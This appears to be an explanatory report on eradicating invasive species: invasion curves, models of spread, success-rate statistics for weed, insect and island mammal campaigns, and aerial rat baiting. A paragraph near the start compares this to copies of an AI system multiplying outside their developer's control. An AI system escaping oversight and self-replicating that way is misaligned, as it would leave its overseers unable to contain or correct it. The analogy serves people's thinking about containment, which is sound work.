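# Eradicating invasive species: success rates, early detection and rapid response

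## What eradication is and how an invasion grows

An invasive species is an organism that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, to a place where it is not native and does harm. Eradication means permanently removing every individual from a defined area, which is much easier when the population is small. In 1999 a routine port survey in Darwin, Australia, found the black-striped mussel, a Caribbean species that grows in thick mats, in a marina of 12.5 hectares. The mussel had probably arrived within the previous six months. Within nine days the authorities had quarantined the marina and poisoned it with 160 tonnes of bleach and 54 tonnes of copper sulphate. This killed everything living in the water, and nobody saw the mussel there in the years that followed. The gypsy moth, a forest insect from Europe and Asia, reached Massachusetts in 1869, but people did not try to eradicate it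 until late in the century, when workers removed its egg masses by hand. Numbers fell, then recovered about ten years later. By 2000 the moth occupied deciduous forest from eastern Canada to North Carolina and as far west as Michigan. A marina is also easier to poison than a forest, so speed does not explain the whole difference.

This record is relevant to AI safety because copies of an AI system that ran and multiplied outside their developer's control would also grow in number while people decided what to do. Campaigns against pests and weeds are one of the few large bodies of evidence on attempts to remove a growing population completely.

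### Eradication, containment and control

The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes eradication as eliminating the entire population of an alien species in a managed area, including resting stages such as seeds, which can lie dormant in the soil for years after the last visible plant has gone. The area matters because clearing a weed from one valley while it still grows in the next only slows its spread across the region. Ecologists call this local removal extirpation.

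The word "eradication" is often used more loosely than this. Some ecologists also count a population as eradicated once it is too sparse to sustain itself, for instance because mates rarely meet, since the remnant then dies out without further control. Politicians and newspapers often use the word for killing large numbers of a pest. Trade rules also encourage agencies to use it loosely. In the 1990s British Columbia sprayed repeatedly against gypsy moths, although new moths kept arriving, partly because the United States would otherwise have required Canadian goods to be inspected or fumigated. Anyone who counts successes and failures has to decide which of these programmes were eradication attempts.

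*Invasive Species Management Options*, guidance from the Pacific Invasives Initiative that draws on work against mammals in New Zealand, describes eradication as usually a one-off operation over a set period. In long-term control, by contrast, managers keep removing animals to limit the damage and do not try to reach every one. Control can greatly reduce an invasion. Florida cut its water hyacinth, a floating weed, from 51,000 hectares in 1960 to about 2,000, a 96 percent reduction, mainly with herbicide. The weed still grows there, in different places each year, and the state still has to pay for spraying.

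Containment means holding an invader inside a boundary without trying to remove it all. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment for the management of invasive plants* defines it as deliberate action to stop a species establishing and reproducing beyond an area fixed in advance. The paper adds that some seeds will always cross the boundary, because they travel partly by chance, so managers must be able to eradicate each new patch outside it. Many infestations, it concludes, are no easier to contain than to eradicate, so containment is often a poor fallback when eradication fails.

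An eradication campaign that kills 99 percent of a population has failed, because the survivors can rebuild it. Suppose a campaign reduces a population of 10,000 to 100, and the survivors double in number every year. The population will be back to 10,000 in under seven years. Killing 99.9 percent would leave 10 survivors, and recovery would take about ten years, only a little over three years longer. A control programme might accept this and repeat the treatment indefinitely, but an eradication campaign would have only delayed the population's return.

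An invasive population can survive repeated treatment because the individuals left after the first round are rarely a random sample. They are the rats that avoided the bait, the seeds still in the soil and the trees behind a locked gate, and a second round using the same method may reach hardly any of them. If a yearly treatment did kill 99 percent every time, a population of 10,000 that doubles each year would fall to 200, then to 4, then almost certainly to none. Removing the last few individuals can cost more than removing all the rest, and the money is needed when the visible harm has gone and funders are inclined to move on. If a few landowners refuse entry, a control programme can still achieve most of its aims, but an eradication campaign cannot succeed.

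An eradication programme can change its goal partway through. In British Columbia's Okanagan Valley, growers and government set out to eradicate the codling moth, an apple pest, by releasing sterilised males to mate with wild females. Over five years the share of traps holding wild moths fell from 98 to 38 percent, and by 1999 damage to fruit was very low. In 1998, however, the programme changed its goal from eradication to suppression across the area. The ecologist Simberloff argues in *Eradication* (2003), a review of such campaigns, that a failed attempt need not be a mistake, particularly where managers would have used the same method for ordinary control.

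### The course of an invasion

Ecologists usually describe an invasion in four phases: arrival, a lag at low numbers, spread and saturation.

Most arrivals are less dangerous than they look, because many founding groups die out. When gypsy moths turn up in western North America, they fail to establish at roughly two thirds of the sites, but nobody can predict which sites those will be.

A population that survives often stays small and local for a while. Giant reed and the shrub Brazilian pepper both remained restricted for long periods, in some cases decades, before spreading rather suddenly. Growth may be slow at first because mates are scarce or because the species needs a change in its surroundings before it can do well. Even a population that is doubling steadily is hard to notice when it goes from 4 to 8 to 16. Some of the apparent lag is only a delay in discovery. One interpretation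 of trapping records in California is that the Mediterranean fruit fly, a crop pest first captured there in 1975, may have lived in the state undetected for up to 50 years, though entomologists dispute whether the flies they keep catching come from an established population or are new arrivals.

The lag is the best time to act, but it is also when action is hardest to justify. Botanists found common crupina, a weed, soon after it arrived in the American West, and Koster's curse, a tropical shrub, soon after it reached Hawaii. In both cases the authorities debated whether the plant would do much damage. By the time they agreed that it would, it had spread too far for eradication to be realistic.

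The species then spreads until it reaches saturation, when it has filled the habitat that suits it and the occupied area levels off. Plotted against time, the occupied area forms an S-shaped curve that managers call the invasion curve. Published versions often attach cost ratios to its stages. The US Department of the Interior writes in *3 in 3 for the WIN* (2024), a progress report on its invasive species work, that established infestations can be "extremely difficult and costly to control."

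### Why the area grows slowly and then fast

The curve can become steep even if the invader spreads at a constant speed. For example, a weed might grow in a circular patch whose edge moves outward ten metres a year. After *t* years the radius is 10*t* metres and the area is π(10*t*)² square metres, so the area grows in proportion to the square of time.

| Years since arrival | Radius (metres) | Area (hectares) | Area added in the latest year (hectares) |
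|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 200 | 12.6 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 400 | 50.3 | 2.5 |

The weed spreads outward at the same speed in year 40 as in year 1, but it covers more new ground each year because its edge is longer. A one-year delay therefore adds more land when the invasion is older, but increases its area by a smaller proportion. Waiting from year 2 to year 3 more than doubles the area but adds only about 0.16 hectares, while waiting from year 20 to year 21 enlarges the area by a tenth and adds 1.3 hectares.

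A constant speed at the edge is a reasonable first guess, and it follows from two assumptions that *Malthusian growth and dispersal in an infinite habitat*, a set of university ecology notes, works through. Individuals wander at random, at a rate that a diffusion coefficient *D* measures, and they multiply at a constant rate *r* per head. If *N*₀ of them start at one point, the density at distance *x* after time *t* is

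*c*(*x*,*t*) = (*N*₀ / 4π*Dt*) · exp(*rt* − *x*²/4*Dt*).

To speak of a radius at all, one has to ignore the few that have wandered furthest. Let *R* be the distance beyond which there are fewer individuals than some small fraction *f* of the number first released, say 1 percent. Then

*R*² = 4*Dr* *t*² − 4*Dt* ln *f*.

The logarithm of a fraction is negative, so the second term adds to the radius, but it grows only with *t* while the first grows with *t*². After a while the first term dominates, and *R* is close to 2√(*Dr*) · *t*. The edge then moves at a speed of 2√(*Dr*). Because of the square root, a campaign that cuts the invader's growth rate to a quarter only halves the speed of the spread.

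Under the same formula, density at the point of release falls at first, because individuals leave faster than births replace them, and starts to rise only after a time of 1/*r*. For a population with *r* = 0.5 a year, an observer at that point would see density fall for two years even though the invasion was succeeding.

The standard test case is the muskrat, a North American rodent. Five animals escaped from a fur farm near Prague in 1905. In 1951 the ecologist J. G. Skellam plotted the square root of the area they had occupied against time and got a nearly straight line, as expected if the edge of the range advances at a constant speed. The slope corresponds to the radius growing by 11.8 kilometres a year. A circle growing at that speed covers about 440 square kilometres after one year and 44,000 after ten. The shape of the curve is more dependable than any single speed. Estimates for the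 muskrat alone range from 0.9 to 25.4 kilometres a year, and the European starling has spread at 200.

Real invasions also depart from the single-circle model, usually by spreading faster. Seeds stick to trucks and insects ride in firewood, starting new patches far ahead of the main one. Moody and Mack (1988), in *Controlling the spread of plant invasions*, modelled a large patch that keeps founding satellites. They compared the area the satellites came to occupy with that of the main patch when managers repeatedly cut back the main patch, destroyed satellites, or did both. Satellites matter because small patches have more edge for their area. A hundred equal round patches that together cover one hectare have ten times as much edge as a single round patch of one hectare, so at the same edge speed they take new ground ten times as fast, until they begin to merge. Many managers therefore attack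 outlying patches first, but later models of giant hogweed and other plants that included local geography and costs sometimes favoured starting with the large central populations.

### Early detection and rapid response

Early detection and rapid response, or EDRR, means searching for new invaders and acting while they are still few and local. It is the second line of defence, after prevention measures such as border inspections. The Washington Invasive Species Council, in *Early Detection and Rapid Response* (2020), places it in the eradication and containment stages of the invasion curve and lists its general steps as detection, identification and verification, risk assessment, and response. Simberloff's conditions for success, which also apply to these steps, include clear lines of authority and a commitment to see the project through.

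An eradication begins when someone detects the invader and a specialist confirms the species, because effort spent on a harmless native lookalike would be wasted. Field crews then map how far the invader has spread, which is called delimitation. The responsible agency decides whether the species is harmful enough to justify a campaign and whether eradication is feasible. It also secures the money and the legal authority to enter land, destroy property or use poison. Crews remove the population and keep searching, sometimes for years, to confirm that nothing is left. In practice the tasks overlap, and crews often find new patches during removal and have to redraw the map.

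An invader keeps spreading until removal begins. Reaction time is the interval between the invader's arrival, or its first detection if the arrival date is unknown, and the start of the campaign. If botanists detect the weed in the table in year 10 and the paperwork takes three years, crews face 5.3 hectares instead of 3.1. There is no agreed limit on how long a "rapid" response can take. One published guideline allows weeks, or one to two years at most. Official usage in the United States is also inconsistent on whether a rapid response must aim for eradication or can aim only for containment. Speed is not strictly necessary, because campaigns have removed mammals from islands long after the animals first settled there.

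### Odds and odds ratios

Studies that compare past campaigns often report their results as odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In an invented example, 15 of 20 campaigns against small infestations succeeded, and 8 of 20 against large ones. The odds of success are 15 to 5, or 3, for the small infestations and 8 to 12, or about 0.67, for the large ones. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 4.5.

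Success rates of 75 and 40 percent give an odds ratio of 4.5, although success is only a little under twice as likely at the higher rate. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates only when success is rare. Researchers still use odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates how each factor multiplies the odds while holding the other factors fixed.

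Converting an odds ratio into a chance of success requires a baseline success rate. If 90 percent of eradications of small infestations succeeded, their odds would be 9. Dividing by the odds ratio of 4.5 gives odds of 2 for large infestations, or a 67 percent chance of success. If only 20 percent of eradications of small infestations succeeded, the chance for large ones would be about 5 percent.

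## What past campaigns say about the odds of success

Published success rates for eradication range from about 4 percent, for one agency's weed programmes in New Zealand, to 88 percent, for 1,550 attempts to remove vertebrates from islands. Mongabay's *Stamping out invasive species has successful track record on islands, study finds* (2022) reports the higher figure. The rates differ partly because weeds, unlike rats, can leave dormant seeds behind, and partly because researchers differ over which campaigns to include and how to treat those still running. Four studies published between 2002 and 2014 compared many campaigns against weeds, insects and plant diseases. All four found that success becomes less likely as the infested area grows, but they differ on how steep the decline is and on whether a quick start helps.

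### Infested area

Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations of 18 weed species that the California Department of Food and Agriculture had tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000 (in *Turning the Tide*, edited by Veitch and Clout, 2002). The department targets weeds that it lists as harmful, and counts an infestation as eradicated after three years in a row without a single plant. For each infestation, its crews record the gross area, over which the weed is scattered and which they have to search again on every return visit, and the net area, which they treat.

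| Gross area (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under way | Share eradicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

They concluded that professionals can usually eradicate an infestation smaller than one hectare, but are very unlikely to eradicate one larger than 1,000 hectares with realistic resources. The evidence for both conclusions is limited. Of the 16 successes below one hectare, 13 were in patches smaller than a tenth of a hectare, roughly four tennis courts. Between 0.1 and 1 hectare, crews had eradicated only three of seven infestations. The upper limit is based on four projects, all unfinished. If the true success rate above 1,000 hectares were 23 percent, the same as in the next smaller size class, there would still be about a one in three chance of all four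 being unfinished.

In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, the weed was thinly scattered and its net area was under one hectare. In the four size classes with any successes, unfinished projects had taken more hours on average than finished ones, so extra labour does not explain why some projects finished. Between 101 and 1,000 hectares, the averages were 17,194 hours for unfinished projects and 1,845 for finished ones. Rejmánek and Pitcairn also checked whether large sites just had more stubborn weeds, and found that the work required rose with area within single species too.

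The odds of success fall much more gently with area for insects. Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, built a database called GERDA that covers 672 programmes against 130 species of arthropods, the group that includes insects, in 91 countries between 1890 and 2010. Of these programmes, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were still running or had an unknown outcome. The analysis of success excludes those 167. Among the 255 programmes with usable area data, each tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success by 1.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 1.5).

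If 80 percent of campaigns succeed when the area is 1 square kilometre, the odds of success are 4 to 1. An area of 1,000 square kilometres is three tenfold steps larger, so the odds are divided by 1.3 three times, or by about 2.2 in total. They fall to 1.8 to 1, a success rate of about 65 percent. The ends of the confidence interval give 75 and 54 percent. With a starting rate of 40 percent, the same ratio would give a success rate of about 23 percent at 1,000 square kilometres.

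If unfinished projects count as failures, the odds of eradication in California fall from 6.5 in the smallest size class to 0.3 in the 101-to-1,000-hectare class. That is a factor of about 22 over roughly four tenfold steps in area, or a little more than 2 per step. Most of the fall comes at the first step. From the 0.1-to-1-hectare class upwards, the odds drop only from 0.75 to 0.3, a factor of about 1.4 per step, which is close to the ratio for insects. That figure is very rough because each class has only 7 to 14 infestations, but it suggests that the main divide in the weed record is between tiny patches and everything larger.

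The two remaining studies come from one European project and share most of their data. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, collected 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, of which 49 percent had ended in an official declaration of eradication. They rarely had an area in square kilometres, so they graded each infestation as local (a single isolated site, such as one glasshouse), regional, national or international. They then tested four factors that managers believe matter: size, reaction time, how much the authorities knew about the species beforehand, and whether the site was an island. Only size had a significant effect. An increase of one standard deviation in size divided the odds of success by about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.7. Even so, 32 percent of the national campaigns succeeded.

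*Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) enlarged the dataset to 173 campaigns, of which 50.9 percent succeeded, and analyzed it with classification trees. This method splits the campaigns in two at the value of whichever variable best separates successes from failures, then splits each group again. With the factors that managers can influence placed at the top of the tree, the first split fell at an infested area of 4,905 hectares. Campaigns below that size succeeded in 66.7 percent of cases, compared with 32.5 percent above it. Among the smaller campaigns, those that also banned movements of possibly contaminated material succeeded in close to 90 percent of cases. *Eradication of tephritid fruit fly pest populations* (Suckling, Kean and colleagues, 2014) also found that fruit flies are less likely to be eradicated as the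 infested area increases.

### Detectability and feeding habits

How easily searchers can find a species seems to matter more than how far it has spread. Tobin and colleagues classed nearly all of their species as easy or hard to detect. They generally counted a species as easy if a sensitive monitoring tool existed for it, such as a trap baited with its sex pheromone (the scent mates use to find each other). The odds of success were 8.1 times as high for easily detected species, with an interval of 3.9 to 16.6. If each tenfold increase in area divides the odds by 1.3, it would take eight such increases to lower them as much.

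The odds of eradication differed even more by how the pest was first detected. They were 4.6 times as high when a trap aimed at that species found it as when a member of the public or a general-purpose trap did, and 26.8 times as high as when someone found it by searching host plants or risky sites. These ratios are less certain than the other main results. Gypsy moth and Mediterranean fruit fly, for which agencies have long had good traps, account for 129 of the 672 programmes. Without those two species, the method of detection no longer had a significant effect, while the other main results held.

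Feeding habits matter partly because they affect how easily people notice the damage. Insects that eat leaves or fruit were the easiest to eradicate, and the odds of success were 14.6 times lower for insects that bore into wood or feed under bark. A borer can spend most of its life out of sight, and managers have few tools against it over large areas, so crews usually remove trees. Agencies can use baited traps, sterile males or scents that disrupt mating against flies and moths, and about 87 percent of campaigns against flies and 86 percent against moths succeeded, compared with 59 percent against beetles. These ratios should not be multiplied together, because the traits they describe overlap. A wood borer, for example, is usually also hard to detect and lacks a good trap.

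Eradication was more likely to succeed against species that feed on many kinds of plant than against specialists, with an odds ratio of 6.2. One would expect the opposite. Tobin and colleagues suspect that the ratio reflects three generalist pests, the gypsy moth and two fruit flies, which account for 169 programmes and which governments attack aggressively because they do so much harm.

These findings help to explain why area matters more in weed campaigns. Pheromone traps attract insects that nobody has seen, and sprays or releases of sterile males can cover a whole district without anyone locating individual insects. A weed crew has to find the plants and return before the survivors and new seedlings set seed. Veitch and Clout note in their introduction that plant eradications typically take a long campaign for this reason. Each additional hectare adds ground that people must walk over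 repeatedly.

The way researchers measured area probably contributes as well. For insects, the GERDA figure is the larger of the area quarantined and the area treated, and a quarantine zone can include a lot of land without the pest. If the recorded area is only loosely related to the area the insects occupy, area will appear to matter less than it does. The two datasets also cover different scales. Rejmánek and Pitcairn's largest class begins at 1,000 hectares (10 square kilometres), which is modest for an insect programme.

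### Time since arrival

The evidence that a rapid start improves the chance of success is weaker than the evidence on area, although managers generally assume that it does. The two analyses by the Pluess group appear to contradict each other. Both measured reaction time from arrival, or from first detection where nobody knew the arrival date. In the analysis of 136 campaigns, reaction time had no significant effect. In the analysis of 173, the probability of success dropped once the interval passed about four years, with the other factors averaged out, and further delay beyond 50 years made no visible difference. Among infestations larger than 4,905 hectares, campaigns that began within 11 months succeeded in 46.6 percent of cases, compared with 15.2 percent for later ones.

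Much of this conflict comes from the methods. The regression on 136 campaigns tested for a steady trend across all delays, from under a month to many decades, and would have trouble detecting an effect confined to the first few years. A classification tree can detect such an effect by finding a threshold, but it can also find a threshold by chance, because it tests many cut-off points in many variables (29 here). When Pluess and colleagues checked the tree with the 4,905-hectare split on campaigns they had held back, it correctly classified about two thirds of the successes and two thirds of the failures, compared with half for guessing. So 4,905 hectares and 11 months are the values that best fitted this dataset, and another set of campaigns would probably give different ones.

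The data also included few slow starts to compare, because authorities began work within a year in 74 percent of the 136 campaigns. A non-significant result from such data does not rule out a real effect. In the interval that Pluess and colleagues report, each standard deviation of extra delay could do anything from reducing the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8 to increasing them by a factor of about 1.3. Reaction time also leaves out the period before detection, so a campaign that began a month after detection counts as fast even if the insect had been breeding unnoticed for fifteen years.

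Delay may also lower the odds of success mainly by letting the infested area grow. A study that already accounts for area would then find little additional effect of time. This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Across the 136 campaigns, reaction time did not help predict the outcome even when the researchers left infestation size out of the model, and reaction time and infestation size were only weakly correlated.

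The weak correlation makes sense because species spread at very different speeds. Muskrats spread farther in one year than a weed advancing ten metres a year does in ten, so the campaign with the longer delay can have a much smaller task. Comparing fast and slow species can therefore hide the harm that delay does within each invasion.

If delay lowers the odds of success only by letting the infested area grow, its effect can be estimated. When the edge of an infestation advances at a constant speed, doubling the time since arrival quadruples the area. With the insect ratio of 1.3 per tenfold increase in area, that divides the odds by about 1.17, which would lower an 80 percent chance of success to 77 percent. With the steeper Californian ratio of about 2.2, the chance would fall to 72 percent. Effects this small would be hard to see in 136 campaigns, but they would add up over several doublings.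 If the species also founds distant satellite populations, the area would grow faster than this calculation assumes.

Tobin and colleagues did not test reaction time, so the largest database provides no evidence on its effect. A study of weeds in New Zealand included the number of years between a weed's first record and the start of the programme, and it also found no sign that starting early led to faster progress.

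### What happens to a whole portfolio

*Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* (Howell, 2012) is useful mainly because it covers all 111 weed eradication programmes that the country's Department of Conservation started between 1998 and 2004. They targeted 43 species at 1,412 infestations. By 2008 the department had dropped 21 programmes and had cleared every known infestation in only four. One of those four had done so only in the final year, so it was too early to be confident that it had succeeded. Of the other programmes still running, nearly half had not cleared a single infestation.

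All four successes had started with fewer than ten infestations and a total area below one hectare, which is consistent with the Californian pattern, but many other programmes of the same size had made much less progress. Across the whole portfolio, neither the initial area, the number of infestations nor the hours that staff spent predicted how much of the work was complete. The best predictor was which of the department's local offices ran the programme. Howell speculated that some offices chose their targets better, searched more thoroughly and kept better records.

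The failures were easier to explain. In 15 of the 21 abandoned programmes, staff had not found the full extent of the weed before they began. Workers fighting butterfly bush in Whangarei found 131 new infestations in four years. Four more programmes ended because the weed would keep arriving from neighbouring districts or from private land that crews could not enter. In 39 percent of the programmes that continued, crews visited fewer than three quarters of the known sites in an average year, and some staff saw little point in spending a day looking for a plant and not finding it.

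The department had expected to finish 47 of the programmes by the middle of 2008, most of them within five years, but only one of the 47 had cleared all its sites. These deadlines were optimistic and make the record look worse, because weed eradications commonly take ten years or more. Some of the programmes still running in 2008 may have succeeded later.

The Galápagos record is similar. Pluess and colleagues report that a review of 30 plant eradication projects on four of the islands found that four had succeeded. All 23 target species had limited distributions when work began, so a small range did not guarantee success even on islands, where the sea might be expected to help.

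The main difference between California's 24 successes out of 53 and New Zealand's four out of 111 is the unit of counting. The Californian figures treat each infestation as a separate case, so clearing one patch of Scotch thistle counts as a success even while seven others remain. The New Zealand figures count a success only when every infestation in an administrative district is clear. The New Zealand programmes averaged about 13 infestations each. If a crew had the best Californian success rate, 87 percent, at each of 13 sites, and the results were independent, it would clear all 13 only about 16 percent of the time. At 70 percent per site, it would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Eradication in the strict sense requires clearing every infestation, so the New Zealand figure is more useful to a manager facing a scattered weed.

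### Missing failures and unfinished campaigns

Howell's portfolio also provides a check on the larger databases, which depend on what agencies chose to publish or tell researchers. Counting unfinished campaigns differently is enough to change the success rate a great deal.

| Dataset | Campaigns | Successes | Share of all campaigns | Treatment of unfinished campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejmánek and Pitcairn | 53 | 24 | 45% | Listed separately |
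| Pluess and colleagues, regression | 136 | 66 | 49% | Counted as failures |
| Pluess and colleagues, trees | 173 | 88 | 51% | Counted as failures |
| Tobin and colleagues | 672 | 395 | 59% | Left out, which gives 78% |
| Howell | 111 | 4 | 4% | Listed separately |

Counting unfinished campaigns as failures, as the Pluess group did with every campaign still running in December 2009, makes eradication look harder than it is. It may also exaggerate the effect of area, because large campaigns take longer and are more likely to be unfinished at the cutoff date. Leaving unfinished campaigns out makes eradication look easier than it is, since some have been running for years with little prospect of ending. For the insect programmes, the success rate lies between 59 percent, if all 167 campaigns with no known outcome failed, and 84 percent, if they all succeeded.

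Researchers also disagree about which outcomes go unreported. Tobin and colleagues think their database almost certainly favours successes, because agencies are reluctant to publicise failures. Simberloff has argued the reverse, that successful eradications often go unnoticed while failed ones become notorious. Both could be true if records miss quiet failures at small sites as well as quiet successes. If agencies had left half of all insect failures unreported, the true count would be 395 successes and 220 failures, a success rate of 64 percent instead of 78.

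Unreported failures would distort the odds ratio for area less than the success rate. If half the failures were missing at every size of infestation, the true odds of success would be half the reported odds, but the odds ratio would stay at 1.3 per tenfold step in area. The ratio would change only if reporting depended on size. If failures on small infestations go unreported more often than failures on large ones, the database overstates success most for small campaigns, and the true decline with area is even gentler.

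A more serious problem has the opposite effect. The databases contain only campaigns that somebody attempted, and one of GERDA's standard reasons for not attempting eradication is that the pest is already too widespread. The very large infestations in the data are therefore those that officials thought they could beat, usually because they had a good trap, a large budget or both. There is some sign of this in the 173 campaigns. In man-made habitats in Europe and the Americas, international campaigns did better than regional or national ones, which would be surprising if area alone decided the outcome. Pluess and colleagues suggest that governments mount campaigns across borders mainly against high-priority pests, such as the boll weevil, a cotton pest, and fund them generously. The ratio of 1.3 therefore describes attempts that officials considered feasible, and a manager who applied it to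 an arbitrary invader spread over a large area would probably be too optimistic.

This kind of selection can hide the effect of climate. In the GERDA analysis, a match between the climate of an insect's home range and that of the invaded area had no detectable effect on success. But the climates overlapped in 95 percent of the programmes where the researchers could compare them, perhaps because insects that arrive in an unsuitable climate die out without an eradication programme.

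The databases have the least information about the people doing the work, the factor Howell's results point to. Pluess and colleagues could find costs for only 35 percent of their 136 campaigns and staffing for 15 percent, so they dropped both from the analysis. For the larger dataset, they asked contributors to rate how well the parties to a campaign had coordinated. In 120 of the 148 replies, contributors rated the coordination as working well, and in only one did they report none. Half of the campaigns in that dataset counted as failures, but the ratings were too uniform to test whether coordination made any difference. Tobin and colleagues found that total cost did not distinguish successful insect programmes from failed ones after they allowed for area, but they had usable costs for only 141 of the 672 programmes.

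Eradication studies remain hard to compare. Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz (2022), in *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant*, screened about 500 articles, kept 37, and listed 24 factors linked in those articles to the success of plant eradications. Even "infestation size" had several meanings in that literature, including the area treated, the area searched and the density of adult plants. The review does not calculate a new success rate. It proposes a common scale on which managers could score each factor to compare campaigns in different countries.

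## Removing rats and other animals from islands

Eradication has worked best against mammals on islands, including some populations that had lived there for centuries. Rats are the most common target. They have colonised more than 80 percent of the world's island groups, mostly as stowaways on ships, and they eat the eggs and chicks of birds that nest on the ground or in burrows. To clear larger islands, crews scatter poisoned bait from helicopters over all of the land, a method developed mainly by New Zealanders from the 1980s onwards.

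### How aerial baiting works

*Rat eradication using aerial baiting* (Broome, Golding and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure in 52 numbered points, and the New Zealand Department of Conservation still lists it as current best practice. Most of the points are meant to ensure that every rat on the island eats enough bait to die.

Before ordering bait, planners assess whether rats could swim back to the island. Broome and colleagues expect any species of rat to cross 50 metres of water frequently. They think Norway rats, the strongest swimmers, could often cross 500 metres every year. Only islands several kilometres offshore are safe from swimming rats, and even there rats can arrive in cargo. Planners also collect DNA from rats on the island and on neighbouring land so that, if rats appear after the operation, they can tell whether these are survivors or new arrivals.

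The usual poison is brodifacoum, which stops blood from clotting. A rat can eat a lethal dose in one night, whereas older anticoagulants may require several days of feeding. Rats die some days later, so they do not learn to connect the bait with illness. The bait is a 2-gram cereal pellet containing 20 parts per million of poison, or 0.04 milligrams.

In New Zealand, crews prefer to bait between winter and early spring, when natural food is scarce, rat numbers are lowest and few rats are breeding. Breeding is a problem because young rats in the nest do not eat bait and may emerge after the pellets have rotted. If a project misses its season, Broome and colleagues advise waiting a year.

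A helicopter carries poison pellets in a bucket slung beneath it, and a spinning disc throws them up to 50 metres to either side as the pilot flies parallel lines using satellite navigation. *The history of the aerial application of rodenticide in New Zealand* (Garden, McClelland and Broome, 2019) traces this kind of flying to pilots demobilised after the Second World War, who spread fertiliser and grass seed over hill farms.

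For the first application, the pilot flies lines half a swath apart, so that every patch of ground receives bait from two passes. If the bucket spreads bait evenly over a width of 80 metres, the lines are 40 metres apart. Each pass drops 4 kilograms per hectare, for a total of 8 kilograms or 4,000 pellets per hectare, which is one pellet for every 2.5 square metres. The overlap is needed because satellite records show where the helicopter went but not where the bait landed. If the bucket jams briefly or a gust carries the pellets sideways, the neighbouring pass still leaves some bait in each rat's home range. The team checks the flight records the same day and resows any gaps. For ship rats, a gap wider than about 15 metres is usually considered too large.

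Pilots make an additional pass over slopes steeper than 50 degrees, because steep land has more surface than maps show (twice as much at 60 degrees) and pellets roll downhill. They also fly another swath around the coast, where rats like to feed and where bait that starts flowing late or stops too early on a flight line can leave gaps. Crews bait cellars, attics, large caves, offshore rock stacks and islets in lakes. The project manager lists all these places in advance and ticks them off.

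Ideally, the helicopters bait the whole island in a single day, followed by three dry nights. If baiting takes longer, rats can move from untreated ground to places where the bait has already disappeared. About ten days later the pilots drop another 4.5 kilograms per hectare, flying in a different direction so that they do not leave the same gaps. The second drop replaces bait that a storm may have washed away and reaches young rats that have since left the nest. In 27 past projects the interval between drops averaged 21 days, mostly because settled weather is rare in a New Zealand winter.

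Brodifacoum can also kill birds that eat the pellets or feed on poisoned rats. Baiting in winter reduces the harm where vulnerable species are away or less active, and managers can take others into captivity. Keepers on Australia's Lord Howe Island moved woodhens, flightless birds found only there, into pens before the island was baited in 2019. Residents had disputed the baiting for years. The woodhen population has since grown from fewer than 500 to more than 2,200, according to Mouse-Free Marion (2026), a South African project that plans to clear Marion Island of mice. Veitch and Clout argue that some deaths are acceptable if the affected species will recover quickly. On New Zealand's Kapiti Island, traps set for possums killed 181 birds, 39 percent of them native pigeons. Pigeon numbers rose as much as sixfold after the possums and then the rats had gone.

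Managers usually wait at least two breeding seasons before they search intensively for survivors. A handful of rats on a large island is almost impossible to find, but two years later their descendants should be numerous enough to leave signs in tracking tunnels or attract a trained dog. Waiting does little harm, because after a failed operation managers must bait the entire island again however many rats survived. If they must decide sooner, for instance whether to release an endangered bird, they can use statistical methods to estimate the probability that the rats are gone.

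### What the 88 percent success rate counts

The 88 percent success rate for island eradications comes from *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), which covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The rate counts only the 1,081 attempts that succeeded and the 146 that failed. The successes make up 70 percent of all 1,550 attempts.

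The success rate excludes 323 attempts. In 167 of these, crews removed the animals but the species later returned to the island. The other 156 were planned, unfinished or awaiting confirmation, so excluding them is reasonable. The 167 reinvasions are harder to classify. They count as successes if the rate measures whether the method can kill every animal, which raises it slightly to 90 percent, and as failures if it measures whether the island stayed clear, which lowers it to 78 percent. A figure of 70 percent is not a valid success rate because it treats planned operations as failures.

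The table gives results for the main groups of mammals, with the rate calculated in the same way as the 88 percent.

| Target | Succeeded | Cleared, then reinvaded | Failed | Success rate | Most common method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 7 | 2 | 96% | Trapping |
| Pigs | 24 | 1 | 2 | 92% | Hunting |
| Goats and other hoofed animals | 150 | 4 | 13 | 92% | Hunting |
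| Rabbits and hares | 74 | 1 | 7 | 91% | Poison |
| Dogs and foxes | 59 | 2 | 7 | 89% | Trapping |
| Rats | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88% | Poison |
| Cats | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87% | Trapping |
| Mice | 51 | 7 | 19 | 73% | Poison |

Rats account for 135 of the 167 reinvasions. New arrivals later replaced one in five of the eradicated rat populations, so the sea keeps rats out less reliably than the headline rate implies. Mice are the hardest of these animals to eradicate, with odds of success of about 2.7 to 1, compared with about 7.4 to 1 for rats.

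Hunting and trapping campaigns against larger animals can take much longer than baiting. Eradicating feral cats from Marion Island took about 20 years, and managers confirmed its success in 1991. These campaigns work only if hunters and trappers remove animals faster than they breed every year, whereas a poison drop ends before a new generation can replace the dead.

Most of the successes were on small islands, and the median island cleared of rats covered about 10 hectares. The success rate was lower on inhabited islands, at 82 percent. Spatz and colleagues acknowledge that conservationists under-report failures, but expect this to have little effect on the overall rate.

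### From islets to South Georgia

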